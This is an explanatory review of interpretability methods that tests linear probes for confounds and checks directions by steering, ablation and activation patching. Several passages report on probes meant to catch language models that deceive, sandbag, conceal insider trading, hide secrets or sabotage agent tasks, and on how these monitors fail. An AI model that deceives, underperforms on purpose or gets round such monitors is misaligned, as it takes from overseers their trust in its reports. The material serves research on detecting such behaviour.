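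The researchers also fine-tuned models to show the behaviour without stating it. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. The missing text may not be the only cause of the drop, because a fine-tuned model may represent the behaviour differently from a prompted one. But a probe that needs text revealing the behaviour is of little use as a monitor, since anyone could read that text.

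*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had merely lost its signal would score about 0.5, so the probe must still have responded to some difference between the edited texts, but it usually scored benign requests above malicious ones.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well a classifier could detect harmful requests from the words alone. They compared probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the datasets they were trained on. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

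When a text-only baseline scores well, the dataset is too easy to reveal whether a probe relies on words alone or detects something more. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. After the researchers paraphrased them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful requests are typically phrased.

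The choice of harmless examples probably matters a lot here. Tsatsos's probes had to separate harmful requests from safe ones that sounded equally alarming, and they still reached AUROCs of about 0.9 on new types of request. Wang and colleagues used ordinary instructions and questions as their harmless training examples, so their probes could separate the two classes by phrasing alone.

### Transfer to new datasets

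Testing on another source can expose a confound that nobody thought of. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of seven text-embedding models to predict foreign-language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. Their baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

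The metric was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors most. When the training and test essays came from the same nine collections, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above the baseline. When they were tested on a collection entirely absent from the training data, they averaged 0.379, which was only 0.043 above the baseline.

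A probe could guess an essay's level fairly well by recognising which collection it came from, without judging the writing. In the Italian collection, 96% of essays are at one of two lower-to-middle levels, while in one English collection 76% are at the upper levels. The collections' rating methods also differed. In one, the level came from the course the student was taking, and in another from judges who compared pairs of essays. Some of the drop may therefore reflect inconsistent labels, so the models could still have a general representation of proficiency.

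Probes for deception seemed to transfer much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers in simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat answers, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

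The catch rates may be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce them only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens' scores instead of each answer's average score. Correcting it lowered the catch rate on the role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

Transfer was also weaker in a smaller model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-play data in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on these three target datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, even when they could use only the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. Those components therefore contained the relevant information,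 but the original probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play and less well on the other datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then used labelled target examples to choose among those 100 components, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. With 8 to 15 components chosen this way, the AUROC rose by more than 0.2 on the two harder datasets. Choosing the same number by variance gave a far lower AUROC on both, so the highest-variance directions in the training data were not the ones that transferred.

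### When the prompt predicts the label

Researchers often obtain lies by telling a model to lie and honest answers by telling it to be honest, so the instruction predicts the label perfectly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions in the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes.

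*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on false claims that models made while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt. In the second, both followed the character's prompt, so the probes could not use a difference in prompts to tell them apart.

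They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for three of the published probes and a new one, all in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
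| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe's training data paired honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, with the dishonest answer contradicting information in the system prompt. This is probably why the probe barely changed when both answers had the same prompt. But it failed worst on the last test, so it had apparently learned to detect obedience.

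Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. But passing known tests doesn't rule out other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's confound tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

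### Confounds that fine-tuning strengthens

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model doesn't remove a confound, because fine-tuning can make the confound easier to detect. Suppose the retailer's researcher uses real complaints, and 80% of the angry ones are about kettles while 80% of the calm ones are about lamps. A probe that detects only the product would have an AUROC of 0.80 if it always identified the product correctly, and 0.65 if it did so 75% of the time. If fine-tuning teaches the model to name products, the probe may identify them far more reliably from the fine-tuned model's hidden states than from the base model's. The AUROC could then rise from 0.65 to 0.80 without any change in how the model represents anger.

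The most likely confounds are the topic, length and style of the fine-tuning data. If angry messages are longer, and the fine-tuned model learned to write longer replies to long messages, a probe may detect the planned reply length instead of anger. Length was also the confound that made a few good answers seem to cure emergent misalignment. Style is a confound when one class resembles the fine-tuning data more than the other does. If the angry messages come from the retailer's inbox and the calm ones from a public chat dataset, the probe may only learn to recognise text that resembles the 20,000 training complaints.

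A probe's failure on a fine-tuned model can also have a cause other than the fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something, for example that they assume the user is a woman. A probe trained on instructions, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models. This probe was also at chance when the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret through its prompt, so it couldn't detect that kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Their "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning did reduce its accuracy.

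The labels can also be unreliable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that learned to deny its secret by rote may not represent the denial as false, and a probe for lying would then be correct not to flag it.

### Matched pairs, new sources and a text-only baseline

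Well-designed pairs of texts can rule out many confounds at once. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) used pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" to find a difference-of-means direction for grammaticality in 25 models. Both sentences are still grammatical at the token just before the error, so a probe there should fail. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of probes with shuffled labels. The paper also tested whether the direction worked on other grammatical rules, as it should, and whether it wrongly picked up properties such as plausibility and factual truth. The direction transferred across many rules and, to some degree, across languages, and the other properties could not fully explain the separation.

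The retailer's researcher can write an angry and a calm version of each message, with the same product, the same problem and about the same length, but the two versions will still differ in some words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matched its 16 pairs of prompts for style, length and topic, but one prompt in each pair mentions a test or benchmark, so its probe might respond to the mention. The researcher could check whether the probe relies on particular words by testing it on angry messages that avoid the words typical of the angry training messages. Messages from another author or shop would also work, provided that the new source contains both angry and calm messages.

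The text-only baseline should use the same training and test messages as the probe. It can be a classifier trained on message length alone or on word counts. A probe on the average of a message's layer-0 hidden states, which ignore context, also works and lets the researcher reuse the probing code. If the word-count classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.96 and the probe reaches 0.97, the messages are too easy to classify. The researcher should then write harder ones, such as polite but furious complaints and cheerful messages full of capital letters, and compare the two classifiers on those.

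A probe that outperforms a word-count classifier uses information beyond vocabulary, but a person or another language model might get the same information by reading the message. For monitoring, the fairer comparison is with a model that reads the text. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe for detecting sabotage by AI agents had a higher AUROC than every text-reading monitor on the same steps of one benchmark.

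## Interventions that test whether the model uses a direction

Even a probe that passes every test for confounds may show only that the hidden states contain some information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and measure the effect on its output.

### A feature that the next layer ignores

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and outputs a weighted sum of them:

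$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Let x be 1 for an angry message and −1 for a calm one. A probe can predict x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has a weight of 0 in the output, so changing it to −1 or 1,000 has no effect. Only h₃ transmits information about x to the output. h₂ is always 0, so a probe can't use it to predict x, but setting it to 1 would raise the output by 2.

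Real networks can contain many numbers like h₁. In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, a matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Many later components read the residual stream, so a direction with no effect is less likely there, but these components may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others.

### Evidence from 2020

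Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A small neural-network probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses.

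Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, and the accuracy fell to about 61% in networks that started with random ones. A fine-tuned language model inherits far more from its earlier training, so a high probe score is an even poorer guide to what its new task requires.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. To remove the property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, projected out the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until new classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

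| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. BERT clearly relied on parts of speech, but removing information about where phrases start did not lower its accuracy, even though a probe could detect phrase starts well. This result depends on the task. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. With that word masked, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

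Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove information about grammatical relations, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage. They also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to near or above its original level for the properties in the table, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those dimensions had destroyed other information too.

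### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer, often at every position from the end of the prompt onwards:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The retailer's researcher could add the anger direction while the model processes calm messages. If the replies become more apologetic, later layers respond to that direction, but the model may not normally use it. In the small network, for example, adding 1 to h₂ changes the output even though h₂ never varies on real inputs.

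Steering can also push the model into states that no text would produce. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The hidden states for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but had a spread much larger than 100. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. The straight line leaves the curve, just as the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a circle is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle.

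The best direction for a probe may also be a poor one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means. A large λ gives almost exactly the difference of means, and a smaller one corrects for correlated noise, much as logistic regression does. In three models, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect that the difference of means had. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

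The earlier example with two correlated numbers suggests why. The angry and calm messages differed only in the first number, and logistic regression subtracted 0.8 times the second to cancel noise. That helps the probe classify messages, but pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with anger. The probe's direction is 39° from the difference of means, so a push of length 1 along it moves the hidden state only 0.78 along the difference of means. At 63°, the angle Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B, the same push would move it only 0.45.

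*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy by restricting the probe to directions with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma.

### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. For each training question, Braun recorded the hidden state at layer 13 twice, once with the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't, and subtracted the second from the first. The steering vector s was the average of 250 of these differences.

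The vectors usually raised the model's average preference for the intended answer on new questions. But they lowered its preference for that answer on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If the differences all have the same length L, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is

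$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{L \,\lVert s \rVert} = \frac{s \cdot s}{L \,\lVert s \rVert} = \frac{\lVert s \rVert}{L}$$

because s is the average of the Δᵢ. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the differences were about twice as long as s, which gives an average cosine of about 0.5. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25, and the vector pointed more than 75° away from a typical question's own difference. Steering was also more reliable when the hidden states for the two answers were further apart along s, as measured by d′.

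Seven training prompt formats produced steering vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format was clearly better than the others, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions.

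Braun also reports that trained classifiers could separate the two answers with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 hidden states used to fit them. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so by Cover's result a hyperplane could separate the 1,000 states under practically any labelling, and the separation is therefore not evidence of a readable feature.

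### Ablation

Ablation subtracts the hidden state's projection onto a direction v of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

If a behaviour disappears, the model needed something that the ablation removed, which may not be the property the direction is named after. Suppose again that 80% of the angry messages are about kettles and 80% of the calm ones are about lamps. The difference of means then includes 0.6 times the difference between kettle and lamp messages, so ablating it also weakens the product information. If the model then names products less accurately, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses anger to identify products. Matched pairs of messages avoid this mistake.

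Setting the projection to zero can also create a hidden state that the model would not normally produce. If the projection lies between 9 and 11 for every message, angry or calm, then 0 is far outside its usual range. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the differences between messages and keeps the projection within that range.

A behaviour may survive ablation because the model also holds the information along other directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction found with PCA reliably changed the language several models wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity. Amnesic probing reduces this problem by projecting out directions repeatedly, though each extra projection may also remove unrelated information.

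### Patching and dormant routes

Activation patching replaces the hidden state for one text, B, with the hidden state from another text, A, at the same layer and a matching position. The inserted vector comes from a real text, so it is usually less artificial than a steered one. If the output changes to match text A, that layer and position carry something the model uses, but the result doesn't identify the feature. To narrow it down, researchers can transfer only the part along a direction v of length 1:

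$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Patching along a direction can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the small network, an angry message has the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and a calm one has (−1, 0, −1). Patching from angry to calm along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the value for anger. But h₃, which normally carries anger to the output, still has its calm value. The output changed because the two messages differ in h₁, and patching that difference along v also changed h₂, which is normally inactive but affects the output. The patch therefore doesn't show that v is the model's anger feature, even though it looks that way from the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that in such a small network one could rotate the axes so that this direction became the genuine one, so their results from a real model matter more.

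They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained directions so that patching along them would make the model prefer the other name. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

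| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect, as it would in the small network. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

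Directions trained to change the output are especially likely to work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted pathways in pretrained models and confirmed that these pathways stayed silent on every benchmark prompt. In a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along trained directions worked mainly through the planted pathways. This shows that training can produce directions that rely on hidden pathways, but not how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

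*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's natural states from those that activate hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues that the kind of effect Makelov and colleagues found can still be meaningful. Activating a dormant pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but it isn't good evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

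### Where a readable rhyme drove the output

Ma and Rui studied rhyme planning by replacing the newline's hidden state at a single layer. This redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, although probes could also decode the rhyme from the newline's state in other large models. A model might keep its original rhyme if it could recover the information at another layer, so they also replaced the states at all layers at once. The table shows how many completions followed the new rhyme.

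| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B use rhyme information from the last word, and the copy that probes can read at the newline has almost no effect. The same is true of Gemma-3-12B, even though probes on that model also did better at the newline than at the next word.

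In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's state changed the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as replacing the newline's state began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They changed only the last word's state, saved the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted these outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The completions followed the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

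These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, but a larger steering test supports them. Steering at the newline with the difference of means between two rhyme groups redirected 85% to 95% of completions in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in the other two large models. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally uses the rhyme information at the newline or only responds when a different rhyme is inserted there. Patching the last word stopped working after layer 30, which suggests that Gemma normally uses the newline, because if it still took the rhyme from the last word, the patch should have changed the rhyme.

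### Controls for a causal claim

A strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so researchers need to compare their direction with random ones of the same length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, researchers steered three models towards "unknown" as they answered factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, refusals to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. On questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction, so these corrections aren't clear evidence that steering recovered knowledge.

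Two vectors of the same length can change a model's output by different amounts. The study therefore measured the average KL divergence each direction caused in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and compared directions at the same divergence. Researchers also need more random directions than the 20 in the reasoning-format study's steering test. Directions fitted to unrelated labels, such as message length, are a stricter comparison than random ones because they follow real variation in the hidden states.

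Testing several strengths helps because a single strength could suggest that a useful direction does nothing or that a damaging one works. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier findings that weak steering can have almost no effect, while strong steering produces broken text. Automatic scores can fail to reflect this damage. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which steers a model between conflicting instructions, one setting scored 0.276 on the automatic measure even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

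Researchers should also decide which outcome to measure and what counts as success before they see the results. In the study of probing and steering, an intermediate direction had to beat the difference of means by at least 10% on new data. The largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, which the researchers reported as a failure. As with probes, researchers should choose the layer and other settings on separate texts.

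The retailer's researcher could decide in advance to measure the share of replies that apologise and the accuracy of the product labels. The researcher could then steer the model towards anger on calm messages, ablate the direction on angry ones, and patch between the angry and calm versions of the same message, with random directions and a message-length direction as controls. The same tests should be repeated on the base model with the same prompts. If ablation reduces apologies by the same amount in both models, the model probably used anger in this way before fine-tuning.
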